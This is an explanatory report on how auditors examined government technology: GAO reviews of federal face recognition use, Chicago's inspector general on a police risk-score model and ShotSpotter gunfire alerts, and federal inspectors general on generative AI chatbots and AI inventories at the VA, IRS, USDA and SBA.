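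GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned or used face recognition, and 14 of those used it in criminal investigations. Staff at all 14 had used systems belonging to states, local police or companies. Thirteen of the 14, including the FBI, had no up-to-date record of which of these systems their staff used. The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was still setting up its record in late 2020.

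One agency had to poll its field staff, who answered from memory. Another told the auditors that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. The auditors shortened the period covered by these questions from five years to two because memories were unreliable. The survey therefore probably understates use. The public version also leaves out how much agencies used Clearview, information that some of them considered sensitive.

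The reasons for not keeping records were partly bureaucratic. The tax service's investigators said they did not track the systems because they did not own them, and the postal inspectors thought governing their use was the owner's job. Free trials made the problem worse. Ten agencies had used commercial services on trial, and the postal inspectors had one for about ten months in 2017. A trial may produce no contract or invoice, so an auditor who looked only at purchasing records would miss it. Some use was also indirect. The US Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a person found dead in a park, and the state agency ran the search through a company's free trial.

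An agency cannot check the accuracy of a face recognition system if it does not know which one its staff use. In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that error rates in the software it tested differed widely by race, sex, age and country of origin, although some products did much better than others. GAO had not asked the FBI to measure accuracy separately for different groups in any of its six 2016 recommendations.

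The GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies track the outside systems its employees used and then assess the risks. By March 2026, the GAO had closed 17 of these 26 recommendations as implemented, and five remained open. It had closed the other four as no longer valid because the agencies said they had stopped using outside systems or had no plans to use them.

The FBI issued a tracking policy in August 2022 but did not give the GAO its risk assessments of commercial systems until June 2025, four years after the audit. Two other Justice Department agencies, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), account for four of the five open items. Neither had assessed the risks by March 2026.

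Most of the agencies that satisfied the GAO on tracking did so by adding a policy, a form or a database field. These help only if staff comply. None of the tracker's entries mentions a check against the vendors' account lists, which would reveal an officer who had signed up with a work email address and told nobody.

### Searches without required training

GAO's next audit, *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), examined how staff used outside services at seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. The agencies had used four commercial or non-profit services between October 2019 and March 2022. The auditors chose these agencies partly because they used many systems, so they do not represent federal law enforcement as a whole. All seven started using the services without requiring any training in face recognition. The six with usable figures ran about 60,000 searches in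 total before any such requirement was in place. Boing Boing's *95% of FBI agents aren't trained on facial recognition tech* (2023) put the FBI's share at more than half, with about 15,000 searches on Clearview and 20,000 on Thorn, a child-protection charity's service.

Training matters because the department's defence of its searches in 2016 relied on people reviewing the results. It covers which photos are suitable and how to interpret the candidate matches, according to FEDweek's report on later GAO testimony. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI ethics council and its privacy unit that certain staff had to be trained before using Clearview. But the FBI only recommended the training, so both bodies had been judging the tool on the basis of a requirement that did not exist. Of the 196 employees who had used Clearview, 10 had completed training in face recognition.

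Customs and Border Protection did not know how much its staff used such services, so the total of 60,000 is probably too low. The GAO had already closed its 2021 recommendation that the agency track outside systems, because a June 2022 policy required staff to tell the privacy office about them. The two findings are consistent because the recommendation covered only which systems staff used, and an agency can have a complete list of systems without knowing how much its staff use them.

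The agencies accepted all ten recommendations, and the GAO had closed seven by January 2026. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, three months after the report. Customs and Border Protection let its two services lapse and told staff to stop using them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement went beyond a written rule. Since June 2024, it has required investigators to complete training before they can get a Clearview account, and it checks its user list every year. The GAO accepted the FBI's new policy as sufficient, and the tracker has no later figure to compare with 10 out of 196.

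### What follow-up achieved

The GAO cannot order the FBI to follow its recommendations, but the Justice Department eventually acted on all three that it had rejected in 2016. Persistence and publicity probably both helped. The auditors repeated their findings to Congress in 2017 and 2019, and most of the evidence that the department had acted arrived around or after the 2019 hearing. The auditors also refused to accept weak evidence for several years, though they were more lenient at the end. The tracker's entries are detailed enough for a reader to disagree with those decisions.

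The tracker did not capture changes in how the FBI worked. FBI staff had already used Clearview by March 2020, when the GAO was still waiting for the last evidence about the bureau's own database. The 2016 recommendations did not cover commercial search engines, so the FBI could complete all six without mentioning these tools. The GAO needed a new audit to find the outside tools and another to find the missing training. Members of Congress requested both audits, and the second was published almost four years after the earliest searches it examined.

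The GAO closed its 2016 recommendations on privacy paperwork after the department sped up its reviews, but in 2023 it found that the department's agencies had not met all the privacy requirements for the commercial services they used. Two recommendations on this were still open in January 2026, and the department had given no date for completing them. The GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, repeated the 2023 findings on training and civil rights policies.

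A recommendation can also be closed while related work is unfinished. In 2023 the Justice Department had no department-wide policy on face recognition, a delay that Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023) attributed partly to funding. The GAO recommended a plan with deadlines for issuing one, and closed the recommendation when the department issued an interim policy that December. The ATF and the Drug Enforcement Administration say the final policy has since been put on hold. Both agencies give this as the reason they have no system for tracking outside tools, although the interim policy already requires one. The hold appears in the tracker for the 2021 audit, while the tracker for the 2023 audit lists the policy recommendation as implemented.

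## Chicago's inspector general and police technology

Chicago's inspector general can look up much of what the police do in the city's own records, whereas the GAO had to wait for the FBI to send it evidence about face recognition. The inspector general has used this access to review two police systems: the Strategic Subject List, a statistical model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, and ShotSpotter, a commercial system that detects gunfire with microphones.

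### Access to police records

In October 2016 the City Council created a deputy inspector general for public safety to review the police. The City of Chicago's *An Ordinance in Relation to Police Oversight* (2016) gives the deputy "full access to all information" that the police or any other city department holds, subject to applicable law. Nobody who has worked for the police department may hold the post. The ordinance also raised the inspector general's guaranteed minimum share of the city budget from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent, which makes it harder for the mayor to cut the office's funding.

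Under the Municipal Code of Chicago, a department has 60 days to answer the deputy's recommendations, and the deputy publishes the reply. Anyone who willfully obstructs a review risks a fine of up to $5,000 or six months in jail. According to a presentation by the Chicago Office of Inspector General (2024), the office can also subpoena testimony. Most federal inspectors general lack that power.

The office has had more trouble when it investigates individuals. In *Request for Information*, a memo to a Council committee, then inspector general Witzburg (2025) complained that city departments had withheld documents in dozens of investigations by claiming attorney-client privilege. In one case the office waited more than a year for text messages from a mayor's city phone. It also needs the approval of the city's chief lawyer to enforce a subpoena. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector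 General's *Advisory Concerning Unannounced Inspections of City Premises* (2025), officials had twice refused its investigators entry in the previous year. Witzburg thought the city's lawyers resisted most when an investigation might embarrass city leaders. Emergency-call records are less sensitive, and the office had already published figures from them on its website before it studied ShotSpotter.

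### A risk score for everyone arrested

The police began using the Strategic Subject List in 2012 and received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it and its successor. The model estimated how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it and calculated the scores from records without names, which the police matched to people afterward. The fifth version used the number of times a person had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for drugs, guns and violence, their gang membership, and their age at the latest arrest. Younger people tended to score higher. The sixth version, which the police launched under a new name in January 2019, dropped drug arrests and gang membership and sorted people into tiers.

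The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that everyone arrested in the previous four years received a risk score, however minor the offence. By July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. People who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the police did not give victims an identification number. Yet a press analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database found that being shot or assaulted predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for possessing a weapon, so the list left out some of the people most at risk.

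The office judged the scores unreliable, mainly because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. A man shot in 2017 would have kept his old score, and a man first arrested that year would have had none. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. The office used "unreliable" to mean unfit for police work. It did not measure how often the predictions came true, and nobody had done so for versions two to five. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had evaluated the first version, but when it published the results, the police announced that they were already using the fifth.

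Police orders let commanders use the scores to help select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers mentioned them in arrest reports. Yet several senior officers told the office that the scores served only to choose people for a social services programme. Few officers seemed to know what a score meant. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people on the list were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. In the police's own data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed gang members.

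Police staff also told the office that no outside agency had the scores. But the office found a 2015 agreement to share them with the county sheriff, and emails to the mayor's office that mentioned whether people involved in shootings had a score. Prosecutors sometimes received the scores too. In the Robodebt case, Australia's ombudsman had accepted similar assurances without seeing the emails that contradicted them.

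The model counted arrests, so an arrest could raise a person's score even after a court had acquitted them. The office recommended that any future model treat arrests and convictions differently. The programme that offered social services also exposed the people it contacted to the risk of harsher charges if the police arrested them again.

In August 2019 the police told the office that they would end the programme, and they ended it on 1 November, a month after the federal grant ran out. They had no plan to pay for it afterwards and did not have a copy of the algorithm, which the university still held. The inspector general's review was already under way and may have added to the pressure, but the end of the grant would be enough to explain the decision. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed to years of public criticism and a study that had found the list ineffective. The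 advisory appeared twelve weeks after the programme ended. Its most immediate recommendations were to delete the old scores, make sure that outside agencies could no longer see them, and check whether any evidence supported what officers now used instead.

### What officers found after 50,176 alerts

ShotSpotter was in full use when the office studied it. When the microphones pick up a bang, an algorithm checks whether it resembles gunfire, and the system calculates the location from the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. An employee of the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. A police analyst passes the alert to the city's emergency call centre, which gives it an event number and sends officers. When they finish, the officers report the outcome, and the call centre records a code for it under the event number.

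In August 2018, Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract covering 12 police districts and became the company's largest customer. The city relied on a bidding competition that Louisville, Kentucky, had run instead of holding its own. In December 2020, it extended the contract to August 2023.

*The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, covers every alert in the call centre's database from 1 January 2020 to 31 May 2021 to which the centre had sent officers. The auditors read the outcome codes and counted 22 types of offence as likely gun crimes. They then searched for the alerts' event numbers in the reports that officers must write when they stop someone. In 843 of the matches, officers had written only the last five of the number's ten digits, and the auditors had to reconstruct the rest.

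| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Police sent to the scene | 50,176 | 100% |
| Outcome recorded | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Any crime recorded | 5,504 | 11.0% |
| Likely gun crime recorded | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Matched to a police stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Gun recovered in a matched stop | 152 | 0.3% |

The 9.1 per cent is a share of all the alerts, including 8,346 with no recorded outcome. Without those, the figure is 10.9 per cent. The report's summary makes the two figures easy to confuse, because it gives the 9.1 per cent straight after the number of alerts with an outcome.

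The higher figure may be fairer. The call centre had marked 8,379 ShotSpotter events as duplicates, and the auditors kept almost all of them because deleting them would have lost useful matches. If two alerts came from one shooting and officers recorded the crime under only one, the other would count as having found nothing. The number of duplicates is close to the number of alerts without an outcome, so the two groups may largely overlap, but the report does not say whether they do.

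The auditors also searched the written accounts of stops for mentions of ShotSpotter and found 1,366 more reports that matched no alert. They read a random sample of 72. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area, rather than a particular alert, as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. One of those ten stops led to an arrest. The sample is too small to show how common this was, but the auditors could not have found it from the outcome codes. If the sensors in a neighbourhood often mistook fireworks for gunfire, people there might face more searches even on nights without an alert.

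### What the nine per cent shows

The figure measures what officers found and recorded, not what the microphones detected. If someone fires into the air and drives off, officers searching a dark street may miss the spent cartridges. Suppose officers find evidence after 91 of 1,000 alerts. If 970 of the sounds were gunfire, officers found evidence of about one real shooting in eleven. If only 400 were gunfire and the rest were fireworks and backfiring cars, they found evidence of nearly one in four. Both cases produce the same 9.1 per cent, so the city cannot tell from the figure how many alerts were false.

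Officers could also find a gun crime after a false alert. The likely gun crimes included more than 1,000 cases of unlawfully using or possessing a weapon. If a firework set off an alert and officers then stopped a passer-by carrying an illegal pistol, the database would count the alert as a success.

The study also did not measure how many shootings the system missed, because it began with alerts. To count those, an auditor would start with shootings known from other sources, such as hospital records, and look for an alert at the same time and place. If there were 200 outdoor shootings in the covered districts in a month and 170 had an alert, the system missed 15 per cent. The police would still need to know how many of the 170 were also reported to 911, since an alert adds little if someone has already called.

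The report did not compare ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about gunfire, although the calls were in the same database. That comparison would have made the main figure much more useful. If officers found evidence after 30 per cent of calls, ShotSpotter's 9 per cent would look poor. If they found it after 8 per cent, ShotSpotter would look about as reliable as residents' calls, and it would also detect shots that nobody reported.

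The count does show how much police time the alerts took. Officers answered about 97 alerts a day and recorded no gun crime for about 88 of them. Over the 17 months, the crimes they did record included 242 murders and 1,131 handgun attacks. The office concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value, and that poor record-keeping might make it impossible to settle the question. That conclusion is reasonable, and it reflects poorly on the city, which had already extended the contract.

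### The company's reply

SoundThinking, the company that runs ShotSpotter, objected to how people used the figure. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argued that readers had wrongly treated alerts without evidence of a crime as false, and that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. The first argument is correct, but the second is circular as a defence of the system's accuracy because it relies on the company's own judgement of the sound. A city could test that judgement by firing guns and setting off fireworks at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers. The inspector general did not test the sensors or the reviewers, and described the technology mainly from public documents.

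Most other research is about whether the system reduces crime. The 2021 report cited a study of St. Louis in which police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 per cent after the sensors arrived, but the researchers could not attribute any significant fall in crime to the sensors. Another study, of 68 large counties between 1999 and 2016, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. These results weaken the case for buying the system but are little help in judging whether its alerts are accurate.

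Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, and both sides have since cited the results as evidence. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reported that homicides fell about 29 per cent citywide in 2025. Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, calculated that they fell about 32 per cent in the areas that had had sensors. The removal evidently did not cause a surge in homicides. But homicides were falling everywhere, and it is impossible to tell from these figures whether they would have fallen further with the sensors in place.

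Supporters of ShotSpotter point to people who lay wounded without help. In *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection ‘pilot’*, Hecke (2026) counted 95 cases since the shutdown in which victims in formerly covered areas appeared to wait a long time for help. Of these victims, 61 per cent died, compared with about 21 per cent of everyone shot in Chicago in 2026. The cases are worrying, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of delay. People with the worst wounds are the least able to call for help, and a reporter is more likely to learn of a body found hours later than of a wounded man who eventually reached hospital. Hecke also gave no count of similar cases from the years when ShotSpotter was running.

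### Why the city dropped ShotSpotter

The 2021 report made no recommendations, so the police did not have to reply within 60 days. The city kept ShotSpotter for another three years. Campaigners made more use of the findings. Campaign Zero included them in the material for its Cancel ShotSpotter campaign, in *ShotSpotter rarely leads CPD officers to evidence of a gun crime*.

Mayor Brandon Johnson, who was elected in April 2023, announced in February 2024 that he would end the contract, two and a half years after the report. According to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Council turns up heat to find replacement for ShotSpotter* (2026), he was keeping a campaign promise to progressive supporters, who thought the system costly and ineffective and blamed it for over-policing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. South Side Weekly reported that the police superintendent, whom Johnson had chosen, and most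 of the City Council disagreed with the decision. The Council tried to override the mayor but failed.

The report probably made the promise easier to defend, because it gave critics an official figure. But the city had the same figure under the previous mayor and did not act on it. Some of the criticism went beyond what the office had found. In The Daily Line, McDevitt listed several reasons for the cancellation, including a complaint that the system sent police to false positives, but the study had not measured false positives.

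*Mayor Brandon Johnson Announces Request for Information* (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2024) invited ideas for other technology when the sensors were about to be switched off. Nine companies, including SoundThinking, later bid to supply a new system, but the city had not chosen a supplier by October 2026. On 20 October, Johnson's chief procurement officer announced a pilot in six police districts. One of its aims was to "independently evaluate vendors' claims". Johnson was running for re-election at the time, and a Council committee was about to hold a hearing on the delay.

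Two weeks later, just over 72 per cent of voters backed the return of gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum (Hecke, 2026, *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*). On 18 November the Council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city has also been changing its plan for the pilot (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*).

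If the pilot goes ahead, the inspector general could repeat the 2021 count on the pilot's alerts and add the missing comparison with 911 calls. The result would be more useful if the call centre first required officers to enter the full event number and an outcome for every alert.

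## US federal inspectors general and generative AI

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reviewed the clinical use of the department's chatbots in late 2025 and early 2026. These chatbots use generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to an instruction, so the same tool can draft an email or summarise a cancer patient's history. VA doctors can copy a chatbot's text into a patient's record, and afterwards nobody can reliably tell which words the software wrote. The VA has nothing like the call-centre numbers that let Chicago's inspector general trace each gunshot alert through the city's records. During 2026, inspectors general at other agencies checked instead whether their agencies had completed the steps that federal AI policy requires.

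### Two chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals and clinics, lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor might paste in an appointment transcript with a prompt, or instruction, to turn it into a clinical note. The doctor can then copy the draft into the medical record or use it when deciding on treatment.

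Two small teams, VHA's three-person National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team in the IT office, coordinated the department's AI work in health care. By June 2026 the department's inventory listed 367 AI systems, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). The two teams gave clinicians training, tip sheets and places to share prompts, but the department did not centrally test the prompts or their outputs. The teams also introduced the chatbots for clinical work without involving the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps oversee VHA's safety programmes. The centre's AI lead had met the institute's parent office once, but further approaches never led to a joint working group.

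The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) opened its review on 14 October 2025, and a government shutdown stopped the work from 20 October to 12 November. The office published a short warning memo on 15 January 2026 and finished analysing its evidence on 5 February. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. The department set a target of April 2027 for its fixes, 18 months after the review began. Neither of the chatbots reviewed could search the web during the review, but by June VHA had reported that Copilot Chat could.

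### What the inspectors had to go on

The department had no means of measuring how much staff used the chatbots for clinical work, so the inspectors looked for indirect signs. They interviewed leaders in VHA and the IT office, read internal documents and meeting minutes, and collected figures from two discussion channels on Microsoft Teams. Over the 90 days to 6 January 2026, the chief AI officer's channel had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies, while the institute's had 4,835 and 585.

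These figures measure interest in the chatbots better than they measure use. The larger channel had about one post for every eight users, so most people were apparently only reading. Anyone active in both channels would also count twice.

The best evidence of clinical use came from a small application that two VHA employees built for sharing prompts. It held 135 prompts, of which the inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the 59 per cent clinical share is a poor guide to daily use, although the inspectors treated the collection as a sample of all the prompts VA staff had written. The prompts do show that staff were adapting general-purpose chatbots to patient care, which is what the inspectors needed to establish.

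The inspectors did not test any of the chatbots' output. They took their error rates from a published study of AI-written clinical documentation, which found a fabrication rate of 1.5 per cent. The researchers considered 44 per cent of the fabrications major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The software also left out 3.5 per cent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were major.

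If the first rate applies to each sentence, about 0.7 per cent of sentences would contain a major fabrication. A 30-sentence note would then have just under a one in five chance of containing at least one, if errors fall at random. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, and a doctor who reads the draft will catch some of them. The study did not use the VA's prompts or patients, and models have improved since it appeared in May 2025. The review found that the department had few safeguards against such errors, but it did not measure how many errors there were.

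The inspectors could have run a modest test by writing ten fictional appointments with known facts and putting each through the 56 shared note-writing prompts. Clinicians would have needed about 47 hours to check the resulting 560 notes at five minutes each. The test would have shown which mistakes the chatbots made with prompts that staff were recommending to each other, though it would not have represented all clinical use.

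The inspectors had access to Copilot Chat and used it to sort their own evidence, including interview transcripts and questionnaire responses. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025), their office, VA OIG, had already reported using AI to transcribe and summarise interviews. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the office also uses Copilot Chat in its audits of healthcare facilities.

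For the chatbot review, the team used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the source material. Clinicians' shared prompts had no such central review. Checking output against the source should catch invented statements, but it would catch omissions only if someone reread the whole transcript, which would use up much of the time saved.

### Why no reports did not mean no harm

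VHA staff report medical errors and near misses to the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Department. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

Suppose a doctor uses a chatbot to summarise a patient's history, and the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. A second doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction. The hospital reports a medication error. The form's list of causes has no entry for AI, and the second doctor probably doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the summary, because it isn't labelled in the record. The first doctor may never hear about the reaction. The report would be accurate but incomplete, and a search for "AI" would miss it.

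The department could not work backwards from the notes either, because it had no way to identify the ones that AI had helped to write. The safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet." In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, its partner in the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but nobody had made a formal decision.

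The inspectors identified no injured patients, and the fact that the search found nothing is not evidence of harm. But with thousands of staff following the chatbots' channels, it would be surprising if nobody had had even a near miss worth reporting. More likely, people did not know AI was involved or had no obvious place to record what happened.

Adding a category to the form will help only if the person reporting knows that a chatbot contributed. A label on AI-drafted text would be more useful, since the department could then compare those notes with others. If doctors later had to correct 30 in every 1,000 labelled notes and 10 in every 1,000 unlabelled ones, that would be a reason to investigate, although the chatbots might be handling harder cases. Labelling is awkward for a general-purpose chatbot because a doctor copies the text from one program into another, so the label would have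 to be copied with the text or added by the doctor.

### A search engine or a scribe

The safeguards that the VA had to apply depended on whether it classed the chatbots as high-impact. The rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, replacing the Biden administration's policy. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or human health and safety.

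OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who thinks a use on the list does not meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. The memorandum does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it would not cover a system like Robodebt.

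High-impact uses require seven minimum practices. For a chatbot that drafts clinical notes, they would mean roughly this:

| Practice | What it could mean for a clinical chatbot |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Run it on realistic appointments and count the mistakes |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data and risks, get a review from a colleague who did not develop it, and have an official sign |
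| Ongoing monitoring | Keep checking the output, especially after the supplier changes the model |
| Training | Teach doctors what this particular tool tends to get wrong |
| Human oversight | Decide who must check a note before it enters the record |
| Remedies or appeals | Let a patient ask a person to review a decision that the AI affected |
| Feedback | Give staff and patients a way to report problems |

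Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and meets other conditions, such as certification by the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

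The VA was also piloting the Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record. The VA classed the scribe as high-impact and applied safeguards under all seven headings, even though a small enough pilot could have been exempt. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so the safeguards were not compulsory for them. Yet most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared told the chatbots to do much the same job as the scribe.

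VA leaders defended the difference by comparing the chatbots to search engines and stressing that each user was responsible for using them properly. The inspectors called the analogy flawed. A search engine finds existing pages, which a doctor can open and judge, while a chatbot writes new text that may combine several sources and add something that isn't in any of them.

The leaders' position is more defensible than the analogy. OMB classifies uses of AI rather than products, and most of what a large workforce does with a general-purpose chatbot is harmless. An email about a meeting room, for example, doesn't need an impact assessment. Doctors are also supposed to read each draft, so managers could argue that the draft is not the principal basis for treatment. The inspectors reasoned similarly about their own use of Copilot Chat, which they said was not high-impact because AI was not the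 principal basis for their decisions.

But under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, and the VA had already classified the scribe as high-impact although doctors could read its drafts too. The inspectors therefore had the better argument about clinical notes. An inventory entry for Copilot Chat as a whole doesn't distinguish writing clinical notes from ordinary office work. The VA could have listed clinical notes as a separate use and applied the safeguards only there.

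The leaders also relied on the memorandum itself. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fairly described part of the memorandum, in which OMB tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation" and to let officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level". However, OMB means trained and accountable officials, preferably those responsible for the results of the AI's use, and does not suggest leaving the risk to individual doctors using the AI. The memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors cited that passage in reply.

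Internal VA emails published by the ACLU (2025) suggest why the first part attracted more attention. In one email, someone who signed as Charles welcomed OMB's new memoranda because they streamlined the VA's requirements and emphasised action and results over studies and analysis.

Other agencies have also read the high-impact category narrowly. The government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening, so the classification depends largely on how far the software's output determines which applicants advance. Like the Dutch agencies that rate the risk of their own systems, American agencies save work by choosing the lower category. Choosing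 it can also make a use less visible, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an individual inventory entry for every high-impact use.

### The warning memo and what followed

Inspectors general normally publish their findings when a review is finished. But during its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VA OIG released one preliminary finding in a memo because it considered the matter critical. The inspectors found that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. They finished the last interview for the memo on 10 December 2025, sent VHA a draft on 5 January and published the memo ten days later.

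The two-page memo cited no specific case in which the chatbots had endangered a patient, as the military news site Task & Purpose pointed out. It made no recommendations, so the legal timetable for answering them did not apply. But the office sent it to congressional committees, veterans' organisations, the GAO and OMB. It also promised to assess the department's response in the final report, so VHA's managers knew that the inspectors would soon check what they had done.

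A missing safeguard is a good subject for an early memo because the agency can quickly confirm or deny that it is missing. VHA could have shown its system for tracking AI risks within days if one had existed. An early estimate of how often the chatbots made mistakes would have been much riskier to publish because more evidence might have changed it.

By June the department had put a representative of the safety centre on VHA's AI Assessment Subcommittee. The centre was planning a standard definition of an AI safety error, staff lessons on reporting such errors, and an AI category in the next update of the reporting system. The centre had already asked for that category before the memo, but the memo probably gave the stalled request more weight. Most of these measures were still plans in June, but they were under way before the full report appeared.

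The full report made three recommendations. The first was to define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed and who oversees them. The second was to evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should apply to the chatbots. The third was to include AI in existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report problems. John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, accepted the first in principle and the other two outright.

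The second recommendation was cautious, because the department could comply by considering the safeguards and then rejecting them. But VHA promised in its reply to issue guidance on staff use of general-purpose chatbots in clinical work. The guidance would require performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, continued monitoring and training. VHA also planned penalties for inappropriate use.

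VHA assigned the guidance to a working group led jointly by the National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's office, the two teams that had promoted the chatbots without consulting the safety centre. The subcommittee that now includes the centre will contribute. VHA's reply included no interim limit on clinical use, so doctors could continue much as before until the guidance arrives. VA OIG lists all three recommendations as open on its web page for the report.

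### Lists that agencies write themselves

The VA inspectors started with a tool already in use and asked how staff used it. Most of the other federal audits of AI in 2026 started with documents required by policy or law, especially the AI use-case inventory. Each agency must list its uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list, with exceptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The inventory is the obvious place for an auditor to start, but it leaves out any use that nobody reported.

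GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the inventory of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The inventory listed ten active uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Most of the uses began in those three years, but the IRS had started 43 of them before August 2022 and had not listed them even internally until 2023 or later. Another 27 were listed several months late, and 11 took one to two years or longer. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not list it until June 2025. GAO also found that the inventory omitted some tools bought to help build criminal cases.

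The IRS had some excuse, because the definition kept changing. Agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. The public inventory omits 65 of the 126 uses because they were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects.

President Trump dismissed the Department of Agriculture's inspector general in early 2025, as he did the VA's. The office's remaining staff began their fieldwork in July 2025 and examined the department's 2024 AI inventory, because the department did not publish the next one until January 2026. The 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. The department had compiled it by asking the people in charge of each use to report it once a year, so USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published on 12 May 2026, concluded that nobody could verify whether it was complete and accurate.

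The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and other help, published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reported that the SBA's first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none close to full implementation. Yet the agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, according to FedScoop. It dropped that tool before publishing its first inventory, so no public inventory covered the period when the tool was in use.

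### Missing files

The Agriculture inspectors' main finding was that 73 of the 82 AI uses had started without an authorisation to operate and did not appear in the department's security database. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the database. An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision that an information system may run, made after reviewing its security and accepting the remaining risk. Departmental rules had required one for every IT system since 2014, long before the department adopted most of its AI.

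The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether they were. The department had not carried out or documented these reviews as required. It had met the requirements for a chief AI officer, a strategy, a compliance plan and an annual inventory. But it had not updated its policies, written a generative AI policy or implemented the minimum practices for high-impact AI by the deadline. The inspectors attributed this to a decision to prioritize adopting AI over controlling it.

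The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, looked for evidence that the agency had checked the data behind its high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that one of the five use cases had documents describing the testing and the other four had none. IRS managers said staff had done the checks, but documenting them had not been a priority.

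The IRS may well have done the checks, but without records nobody can tell whether they were adequate or repeat them when the data change. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, also reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. The IRS promised that by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI already in use.

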